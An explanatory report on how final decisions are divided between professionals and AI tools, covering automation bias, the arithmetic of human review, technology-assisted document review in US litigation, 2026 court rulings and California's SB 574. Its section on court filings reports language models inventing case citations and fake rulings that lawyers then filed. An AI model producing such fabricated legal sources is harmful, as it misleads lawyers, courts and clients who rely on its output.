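# Who makes the final decision when AI assists lawyers, doctors, pharmacists and teachers

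## What it means to have the final decision

Lawyers, doctors, pharmacists and teachers use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of their work, and lawmakers, courts and licensing boards have begun to specify which decisions a person must still make. A lawyer edits a brief drafted by a program, then files it. A radiologist reads a mammogram with the software's suggested rating next to the image. A pharmacist compares a photograph of a filled vial with a reference picture while a program marks whether the pills match. A teacher reads an essay that a program has already graded, and keeps or changes the grade.

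In each of these jobs, the final decision is the step after which an output takes effect for a client, patient or student without further human approval. For example, a brief goes to the judge or a pharmacist hands over a vial. A professional's sign-off, meaning a recorded approval of the output, usually marks this step. An approval counts as a sign-off even if the professional did not look closely at the output, so a signature is weak evidence of who actually made the decision.

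### Four roles for the software

When software drafts, it produces text or other material that the professional reworks before anyone relies on it. When it flags, it picks out items for a person's attention, such as two drugs that interact badly or a document that may be privileged. When it recommends, it proposes a specific answer, such as a diagnosis or a grade, which the professional either accepts or overrides by making a different decision. When it decides, its output takes effect without anyone approving it first.

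One product can play several of these roles at once. If a pharmacy program flags suspicious vials and the pharmacy ships the rest without checking them, the program has made the final decision on every vial it did not flag.

In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual let an algorithm decide school-leaving grades by standardising them using each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

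Recommending is harder to classify, because it can turn into deciding without any change to the software. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the European Union's institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. In its view, a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has added nothing, so the process is in effect automated. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated.

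### What a licence does

Most rules about who must decide apply to licence holders. A licence has a scope of practice, which lists the tasks that its holder may do and others may not. It also brings a standard of care, the level of skill and care against which a court or licensing board judges the holder's conduct. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that courts base this standard on the profession's customary practice, so a professional who departs from custom runs a greater risk of liability. Licence holders can also be disciplined and may lose the right to practise.

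Discipline is the hardest part to apply to software. The threat of a sanction may bring a lawyer back to the professional standard, but it has no effect on a machine-learning system, and the more independently the system runs, the less sense it makes to punish its programmers instead. The article therefore relies mainly on the licensed person who supervises the system, but adds that even a properly licensed professional is not qualified to supervise technology they do not understand.

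Teaching fits this scheme badly. Public school teachers commonly need a state certificate, but university teachers generally hold no licence, and neither do many people who score standardised exams. No board can strike them off, so any rule on what they may leave to AI has to come from somewhere else, such as an employer, a testing contract or a general law on AI.

### Three forms of review

Under item-by-item review, a human checks every AI output before it takes effect. This is the only arrangement in which a person makes the final decision on each case, and it is also the most expensive.

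Exception review is cheaper because a human checks only the outputs that the system flags or that someone contests, and everything else goes through. Its weakness is that reviewers cannot correct errors in cases that never reach them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a scheme in which AI looks for mistakes in payments under SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and human reviewers correct the ones it flags. Its central assumptions were that the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flagged. Together, they fix 64% of the detectable errors and none of the undetectable ones. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, AI-only review brought 21 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can reach cases the AI never flagged, raised the number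 to 27. These figures come from a simulation, but the reason for the gap would apply to any exception review.

In sample review, a human checks a random sample of outputs to estimate the overall error rate. If a reviewer checks 200 graded essays and finds 10 wrong grades, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, and the true rate plausibly lies between about 3% and 9%. That estimate may be enough to justify stopping or retraining the system. But the review doesn't correct wrong grades outside the sample, so the software made the final decision for those students.

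### Four kinds of rule

A non-delegation rule forbids professionals from handing a specified task or judgment to an AI system. For example, California's SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026, forbids attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. While the bill was pending, a commentary in Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raised the question of what "delegate" means. A lawyer who reads an AI-generated argument carefully before adopting it has presumably not delegated, but it is much less clear whether a lawyer who only skims the first page has.

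A duty to verify instead requires professionals to do something. SB 574 also includes such a duty. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), attorneys must take reasonable steps to check the accuracy of what generative AI gives them and must correct its errors. Florida's rule is narrower. Since June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing there has had to represent that the legal authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. A commentary on Mondaq observes that the rule regulates the filing and its citations, whatever technology the signer used. Such a rule is comparatively easy to enforce because there is a clear answer to whether a cited case exists.

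Other rules protect the professional's ability to disagree. AB 1979, a California health care law, covers clinical decision support systems, meaning software that gives clinicians a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when such a system informs care. The duty falls on the institution, and a clinician who has this ability may still not use it.

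The remaining kind bans decisions based solely on AI. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes an April 2026 version of AB 1979 that barred any clinical decision based solely on the output of a clinical decision support system. The word "solely" is a problem because almost any human contribution might count as a second basis for the decision.

The differences matter when a doctor glances at a recommended diagnosis and approves it within seconds. If she has a duty to verify, she has probably breached it. It is arguable whether she has delegated her judgment or based the decision solely on the software. But an employer who left her free to disagree has met a duty to preserve that freedom, even if she never uses it. The Mondaq commentary raises the same problem about a pending New Jersey bill, A4731, which would have the state write a model AI policy for its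 licensing boards to adapt. The boards would have to distinguish appeals to "professional judgment" that reflect meaningful review from those that conceal the lack of it.

People may also have a formal right to disagree with a system but little practical ability to do so. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a technical means to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's employment service did not meet several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019, when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

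### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority may fail to see the error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when checking it oneself would have shown it to be wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical software. The European Union's AI Act names it in its article on human oversight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake it produces: errors of commission, in which the professional follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained the bias by the way people allocate limited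 attention and found that people skip their own checks most when they are under mental load, as staff in a busy pharmacy often are.

In a simple experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People misclassified 4% of those images when working alone and 32% to 35% when the AI's advice was on screen. The task was well within their ability, so the advice must account for most of the difference.

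Agreement with a wrong output does not always show bias, though, because people and software can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors agreed with a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who never saw the suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this unassisted group, researchers would have attributed all 29 errors to the software.

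The bias also depends on how the output looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer from a program that cites its sources. Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one kept their own in 64.6% of cases. They did so in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that a citation supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. These counts are small. The physicians' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the program, so assistance can raise average accuracy while making one kind of error more likely.

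How much harm follows depends on how often the software is wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the error.

### The arithmetic of review

A short formula shows when human review pays. Let N be the number of outputs, e the share that the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them to something wrong. After item-by-item review the number of errors left is

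N·e·(1 − d) + N·(1 − e)·w

The first term counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts those the reviewer introduced. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs with e = 5%. The values are illustrative and do not come from any profession.

| Review | AI errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| d = 60%, w = 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
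| d = 30%, w = 2% | 35 | 19 | 54 |

The weak reviewer in the last row leaves more errors than there would be without a reviewer. She catches 15 mistakes but makes 19, because only 50 answers were wrong to begin with and 950 were right. In general, review reduces errors only if e·d is larger than (1 − e)·w. At an error rate of 5%, d must be more than 19 times w.

That threshold rises as the software improves. If e falls to 1%, d must be more than 99 times w, and even the better reviewer in the table increases the number of errors from 10 to 13.9. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA made a similar argument about medicine. According to Medical Economics, the essay argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. The essay is a perspective on existing data, and the arithmetic supports its claim only where d is low or w is high.

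The reviewer's detection rate, d, also changes when the system's error rate, e, changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches proposed by commercial face recognition programs. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but the ones that remained were harder for people to spot. Human review still removed a significant number of errors under a range of settings, so the finding is not a reason to drop it. But a detection rate measured on one version of a system may not hold for the next.

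A detection rate alone doesn't show how well a person checks AI output. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the extreme case of a checker who detects every error by rejecting everything. An evaluation of a human check therefore needs both the detection rate (d) and the rate at which the checker wrongly rejects correct work (w), but many evaluations report only d.

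Few studies measure both how often professionals catch an AI's mistakes and how often they accept its correct answers, but one in pharmacy comes close. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled vials with reference pictures. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the program judged the vial a match. They caught 76.7% of its wrong approvals and accepted 99.2% of its correct ones. The other half also saw the program's confidence level. They caught 83.3% of its wrong approvals but accepted only 94.1% of its correct ones. If 5% of the program's approvals were wrong, and rejecting a correct vial also counted as an error, the first group would leave about 19 errors per 1,000 approvals and the second about 64, compared with 50 if no one reviewed them.

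But 56 of those 64 are correct vials that a pharmacist has sent back for another look, which takes a few minutes. Only about 8 are wrong medicines going to a patient, compared with about 12 in the first group. Each pharmacist saw just two wrong approvals, so the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance. The formula counts every error equally, so anyone using it to judge a human check first has to decide how many needless rechecks are as bad as one wrong medicine.

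## Document review in litigation

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. This stage, called discovery, can cover millions of emails, chat messages and files in a large case. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, allows a party to obtain nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case".

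Somebody has to decide whether each document is relevant to the other side's request ("responsive") and whether it is privileged. Privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice, and a related protection covers material that a party prepared for the lawsuit. Relevant documents that are not privileged go to the opponent, which lawyers call producing them. The final decision is therefore whether to produce a document or withhold it. A wrongly withheld document is hard to spot from outside because the opponent does not know what it hasn't received.

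### How technology-assisted review works

In a traditional review, a team of lawyers reads everything, often with junior contract lawyers making the first pass. Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces most of that reading with a prediction. The classic version has four steps:

1. Lawyers who know the case read a sample of documents and code each one as relevant or not relevant. This is the training set, or seed set.
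2. A classifier learns from those codes which features go with relevance. It then scores every other document and ranks the collection.
3. The lawyers choose a cutoff. Reviewers read the documents above it and confirm or reject each one. Nobody reads the documents below it.
4. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents below the cutoff, known as the discard pile, to estimate how many relevant ones it contains.

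A later variant, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The system retrains as reviewers work and shows them the documents most likely to be relevant next. The reviewers stop once relevant documents become rare.

In either version, reviewers review each document above the cutoff and make the final decision on its relevance. Below the cutoff, the software makes the final decision, and lawyers check only a sample of the documents.

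### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the documents selected by the system that are relevant. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant and were therefore missed.

Take a collection of 1,000,000 documents. The system puts 100,000 above the cutoff, and reviewers confirm 80,000 of them as relevant, so precision is 80%. The other 900,000 go to the discard pile. Reviewers then read a random 3,000 of the discards and find that 30 are relevant, which makes the estimated elusion rate 1%. One percent of 900,000 is 9,000 missed documents, and so

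recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

The 3,000 documents the lawyers read may, by chance, contain a higher or lower share of relevant documents than the 900,000 they will never open. By the usual approximation, the 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.64% to 1.36%, or roughly 5,800 to 12,200 missed documents. That puts recall between about 87% and 93%.

One limitation of the recall estimate is that it leaves out documents removed before the review began. Parties often run keyword searches first and give the system only the hits. If the keywords caught 85% of the relevant documents and the review found 90% of those, overall recall would be about 77%, and sampling the documents the review discarded would not reveal the difference.

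The people who review the sample of discarded documents usually work from the same instructions as the people who coded the training set. If those instructions define relevance too narrowly, the system learns that definition and the reviewers apply it again when they check the sample. The recall figure then looks excellent even if relevant documents were discarded.

### The lawyer's signature

Rule 26(g) requires at least one attorney of record to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the attorney certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. If a certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both.

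The rule's stricter standard, "complete and correct", applies to the disclosures that parties must make without being asked, such as the names of their witnesses, not to responses to requests. A lawyer who signs for a production with 90% recall has therefore not falsely certified that it contains everything. If she later learns that the response is materially incomplete, Rule 26(e) requires her to supplement it.

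The lawyer who signs is therefore approving the review process. A lawyer can check every citation in a brief, but no one person could read a million documents and vouch for each relevance decision. This was already true when large teams did the reading.

Courts accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) fairly readily. In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, held in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* that computer-assisted review "now can be considered judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases". He made counsel responsible for designing an appropriate process with quality control testing. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he described it as "black letter law" that courts will permit a producing party to use TAR if it wants to.

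The other reason was that manual review looked less reliable than lawyers had assumed. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collect some older measurements of overlap, which is the number of documents that two reviewers both marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. In a 2010 study, two teams re-reviewed documents from a Justice Department request, and each had an overlap of only about 0.16 with the original reviewers. Even a single archivist who judged the same records at different times reached an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81.

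TAR did reasonably well by comparison. Grossman and Cormack's influential 2011 article used 2009 trials on 569,034 emails, in which TAR's precision ranged from 67% on one topic (with 87% recall) to 88% on another (with 69% recall). The overlap figures make it difficult to treat full manual review as the safe standard, though they don't prove that software is better than people, since a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong.

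### Review by a prompted language model

Generative AI changes the first three steps. It needs no training set. Counsel write a prompt that describes the case and the criteria for relevance, much like the manual they would give to a team of contract lawyers. They test the prompt on documents that people have already reviewed, revise the wording, and run the model on the whole collection, where it assesses each document's text against the prompt.

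One product of this kind, Relativity aiR, returns a relevance rating, citations to passages in the document and a written rationale. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool also produces an argument against its own prediction, listing assumptions or further facts that could reverse it. A reviewer who checks an individual prediction therefore has more to go on than a score. But nobody has to check individual predictions, and the purpose of the tool is largely to avoid that work.

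The best available comparison comes from a case study by the law firm Redgrave, which Cormack and Grossman reanalysed. Redgrave used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry to compare aiR with a process built on Relativity's older learning system, RAL, in which contract lawyers confirmed each relevant document. A subject matter expert independently coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's coding, aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the older process had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

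That looks like a clear win for generative AI on recall, but the two processes differed in more than the software. In one, people had the last word on each selected document. In the other, they did not. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule applied to both:

| Who makes the last call on selected documents | Recall with aiR | Recall with RAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract lawyers confirm each one | 59.5% | 64% |
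| Software alone | 88% | 97% |

Most of the headline difference disappears. However, the 97% needs a caveat because the older system had sent reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Only about 7% of the collection was relevant, so roughly nine in ten of the documents sent would have been irrelevant. Producing all 34,409 would be a poor way to run a case, and Cormack and Grossman accept that courts would probably consider the cost disproportionate.

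Human confirmation lowered aiR's recall by about 28 percentage points, because the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The expert would also have rejected 61% of the documents they marked relevant. On a stricter setting, aiR's overlap with the expert was 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the contract lawyers. If the expert was right, the item-by-item check removed many relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones.

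The evidence comes from only one case, with 73 relevant documents in the sample. The prompts are confidential, and a model may do unusually well on litigation as heavily publicised as the opioid cases. The person who wrote the prompts may also have understood relevance the same way the expert did. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the result because they developed the continuous active learning methods that perform best in their paper. One version, trained on 2,000 contract-lawyer decisions, roughly matched aiR on both settings. Still, the data undermine the assumption that adding a human reviewer to each relevance decision makes a production more complete.

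In January 2026, attorneys at Winston & Strawn predicted in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News) that language models would not substantially replace traditional relevance review that year. They expected more use in related tasks such as issue analysis and privilege screening.

### The 2026 rulings

The first prominent test came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in the Northern District of California. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over its files, and the target population for Relativity's aiR was 204,444 documents. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final relevance calls, and that people would review samples from each category as quality control.

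The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to skip the keyword step, run aiR over the complete files of 19 employees, and disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers. On 30 June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these requests. The complete files would have come to several terabytes, which she considered disproportionate, and the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular search string was too narrow. She refused the disclosures under the usual rule against "discovery on discovery", which requires a party to point to a specific deficiency in what it received before investigating how the other side searched.

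DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance determinations. "Accept" overstates what happened because, as DLA Piper also notes, the plaintiffs never challenged that use and the court did not question it. Berman and colleagues more carefully treat the lack of a dispute as a sign of growing acceptance rather than a ruling. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal did address AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, it declined either to prescribe or to forbid the practice, and found it not generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks.

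The ruling on metrics may matter more in practice. Only the producing party has the discarded documents, so only it can measure elusion. An opponent who must identify a gap in the production before seeing the figures has to find it using only the documents it received.

Two other orders from the same district, both within a week of *Schulte*, gave the requesting side more. In *FTC v. Uber*, Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant, and the Federal Trade Commission suspected that they were defining relevance too narrowly. Uber attributed the low rate to its broad search terms. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson observed that nobody could tell which explanation was right without data. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 nonprivileged documents that its reviewers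 had marked not relevant in the initial seed set. The sample addresses a blind spot in elusion testing because it lets an outsider with a different interest examine the reviewers' definition of relevance. Uber's recall target of 75% allowed about one in four relevant documents to be missed. Hixson refused to raise it to 85%, mainly because the production deadline was 11 days away.

There is a precedent for auditing plaintiffs' lawyers in this way. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers in which a court, in June 2025, let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to test their lawyers' decisions about relevance.

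In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to much fuller disclosure. Their protocol, which the court entered on 7 July 2026, requires them to disclose every prompt and to send a marked-up version within three business days of any change. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) calls this surprising, because lawyers usually treat review instructions as protected work product. The parties must also sample the documents that the AI excluded, at a 95% confidence level with a 2% margin of error, which by the standard formula means about 2,400 documents. They expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate).

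That ceiling can still allow low recall. In the example of 1,000,000 documents, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of about 75%. If reviewers had confirmed only 8,000 relevant documents and discarded the same 900,000, the same rate would mean recall of about 23%. A party that negotiates only an elusion limit may get very little from it. It also needs a recall target, or at least the counts needed to calculate recall.

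### Privilege review and clawback

Decisions about whether a document is privileged usually get closer human review. The Cerebras protocol, for instance, requires a person to confirm them, according to *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, an episode of the podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger.

One reason is that a miss harms the reviewing lawyer's own client. Suppose that 2,000 of the 80,000 relevant documents are privileged and that software catches 90% of them. That recall would be respectable in a search for relevant documents, but here the opponent would receive the other 200 confidential legal communications. Privilege also depends on facts that may not appear in the document, such as whether an in-house lawyer was giving legal or business advice.

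The legal consequences used to go well beyond the document itself. The 2007 minutes of a federal rules committee, published by U.S. Courts, record members' concern that a court might find a waiver covering the whole subject matter, which would also apply in other cases. Parties spent heavily on review to avoid this, even when many of the documents didn't matter to them.

Two rules now limit the damage when a party produces a privileged document by mistake. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B), the party can notify the recipient, who must promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and may not use it until the claim is resolved, a procedure lawyers call clawback. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers waiver. By default, protection depends on whether the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and to correct it. A lawyer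 who had left privilege decisions entirely to software would have to defend that choice as reasonable.

Under *Rule 502*(d), a federal court may order that disclosure in a pending case does not waive privilege or work-product protection, either in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* quotes the explanatory note, under which such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party". Since December 2025, amendments adopted by the Supreme Court (2025) have required parties, when they first plan discovery, to discuss when and how they will claim privilege and whether to request such an order.

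With an order in place, a party could automate much more of its privilege review without risking waiver. Most lawyers would still hesitate, I think rightly, because the opponent still knows what it read after returning a document, and clawback begins only once somebody notices the mistake.

 

Human privilege review also goes wrong when a party withholds too much. In July 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon's privilege review in the FTC's monopolization case raised "serious questions", ordered the company to produce several documents, and allowed the agency to seek a fresh review (Wilts, 2026, *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*).

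### Rare but decisive documents

Recall counts every relevant document equally, even though some matter more to a lawsuit than others. A case may depend on one email in which an executive admits to knowing about a defect, and a review with 90% recall could miss that email while finding 80,000 routine invoices.

Sampling gives almost no protection against discarding a few decisive documents. If ten of them are among the 900,000 discards, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including at least one. The lawyers would see a reassuringly low elusion rate whether or not the sample included one.

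Defenders of TAR reply that manual review misses such documents too, and the Redgrave data give them some support. Contract lawyers missed 34% of what the expert considered relevant, so having people read everything can't be relied on to catch every important email. But this doesn't show that the two methods miss the same kinds of documents. The 34% covers both routine and decisive documents, and a reviewer may well notice a confession that resembles ones she has seen in the news. Reviewers also tend to make different errors, so one may catch the kind of document that another overlooks, whereas a model that misreads a code word in one email is likely to misread it in all of them.

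Targeted safeguards therefore work better than a larger random sample. Lawyers can search separately for the people, dates and phrases most likely to matter, and read those results themselves however the model rated them. The Cerebras protocol requires the parties to identify file types that the AI cannot handle, such as images or badly scanned pages, and to explain how they will review them instead. Enlarging the random sample tenfold, to 30,000 documents, would turn up at least one of the ten decisive ones only about 29% of the time.

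## Court filings and arbitration: California's SB 574

Some lawyers file court briefs without checking the cases they cite, even though a brief rarely cites more than a few dozen. A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume numbers and page numbers. A model can therefore produce a convincing citation to a case that no court decided.

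### Invented citations

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without reading the cases. When neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions, the two lawyers submitted supposed text of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 for failing to check ChatGPT's work and for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

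Many more cases followed. In an analysis dated 1 July 2026, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee reported 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-invented material, most often fake citations. The count comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It includes cases in which people represented themselves, and it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

Two episodes from 2026 appear in the legislative analyses on CalMatters. In April the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, brought charges against two attorneys over false AI-generated content in court filings, and a third agreed to a licence suspension. In June a federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial and fined lawyers on both sides, because both had filed briefs with fake citations. The Mississippi case is more worrying because opposing lawyers have good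 reason to look up each other's cases, and that safeguard is much weaker if both sides have stopped checking.

### What the profession's rules already required

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and applies existing duties to the new tools.

Competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA accepts a form of sample review for some work. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts, for instance, may not need to read every one if she has first tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

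Under the duty of candour, a lawyer may not make a false statement of law to a court and must correct one she has already made. She therefore has to check an AI draft's citations and legal analysis before filing it.

A firm's managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and other staff under them comply. The opinion also warns lawyers against relying solely on AI for tasks that call for professional judgment, which is similar to the non-delegation rule that California has now enacted.

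### The duties of attorneys under SB 574

Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* described State Senator Tom Umberg's SB 574 as the first legislation of its kind in the United States. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The act has no urgency clause and sets no start date, so under California's general rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

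Most of the duties are in a new section 6068.1 of the Business and Professions Code. The section specifies no penalty, but a breach would probably lead to professional discipline because the section is part of the act under which the State Bar regulates attorneys.

The enacted text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, bans attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but defines neither "delegate" nor "practice of law". The lack of a definition for "practice of law" matters for document review, where LinkedIn's lawyers, for example, let a generative tool make the final relevance calls. In *Lola v. Skadden*, a 2015 overtime case brought by a contract lawyer who had reviewed documents, the parties agreed that someone doing tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law. If California courts took that view, the ban would cover fewer tasks as software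 improved, because any task AI could do alone would stop counting as legal practice. A court could avoid this by asking whether the task calls for legal judgment, regardless of who or what performs it.

The ban applies to attorneys, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives legal advice directly to the public. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in its update *SB 574 Advances* (2026), expected the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using generative AI as a tool.

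Under SB 574, the attorney's duty to take "reasonable steps" to verify and correct AI output covers client memos as well as briefs, and the attorney can have someone else do the checking. Until July 2026, the bill also mentioned material that others prepare on the attorney's behalf. Without that phrase, it is unclear whether a partner who signs an associate's AI-assisted draft has "used" AI, though the partner's ordinary duty to supervise would still apply.

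**Disclosure.** An attorney who uses generative AI must tell the court, and this duty covers every document she files. For content provided to the public, she only has to consider disclosing it. The amendments of 2 July added the court requirement, which has no minimum threshold. A commentary on Mondaq advises firms to identify "material AI involvement" before a filing reaches final review, but the provision does not use the word "material".

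The act also defines generative AI by what a system can generate, regardless of how the lawyer used it. Staff of the Assembly's appropriations committee noted that this definition probably covers AI features built into legal research platforms, which would increase the number of disclosures. A lawyer who only searched for cases on such a platform might therefore have to make a disclosure.

**Confidentiality.** An attorney may not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access is restricted to her and to people she has authorised who have a duty to protect the information. Personal identifying information includes parties' addresses, dates of birth, and medical and financial details. *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass senate, head to assembly* (Adams, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary case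 files are full of such data, so a lawyer can't assume that facts from the file are safe to enter.

An earlier version of the bill also treated a system as public if it trained on a lawyer's data without her authorisation. The enacted test depends only on who can access the information, so a contract that limits access but lets the vendor train on client documents is harder to classify. A lawyer's other ethical duties may require the client's informed consent even for a restricted tool, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* (May 2026).

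### Personal verification of citations

The strictest duty for lawyers is in section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the state's counterpart to the federal rule on signing court papers. Before a paper goes to the court, "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" must have personally verified every citation in it, whether or not AI was used. A lawyer who copies a citation from her own ten-year-old brief, for example, has to verify it too. She breaches the clause if she skips the check, even if the citation is correct.

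This is item-by-item review. Suppose, for illustration, that a brief has 40 citations and each has a 1% chance of being invented. The brief then has about a 33% chance of containing at least one fake. If a lawyer checks every citation and catches 95% of fakes, the chance that one remains falls to about 2%. If the brief contains one fake and she checks ten citations at random, there is a 25% chance that the fake is among them. Sampling might be adequate for contract summaries, but it is a poor way to check a brief.

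The wording comes from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal in which an attorney's brief contained 21 fabricated quotations out of 23. He told the court he hadn't known that generative AI often invents legal sources. The court fined him $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning. The legislature adopted its formula, then loosened it:

| Stage | Who has to check | What they have to do |
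| --- | --- | --- |
| *Noland* opinion, 2025 | The attorney responsible for the filing | Personally read and verify |
| Bill text, January to early August 2026 | The attorney responsible for the filing | Personally read and verify |
| Amendment agreed in committee, but absent from the bill's text | The filing attorney or an attorney under their supervision | Personally read |
| Bill text from 13 August, and the enacted law | An attorney responsible for the filing | Personally verify |

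The original wording worried law firms. Farella Braun + Martel explained in May that junior lawyers and paralegals often check citations at lower hourly rates, but that the bill seemed to require the responsible attorney to read every source personally. The firm expected this to raise the cost of legal services.

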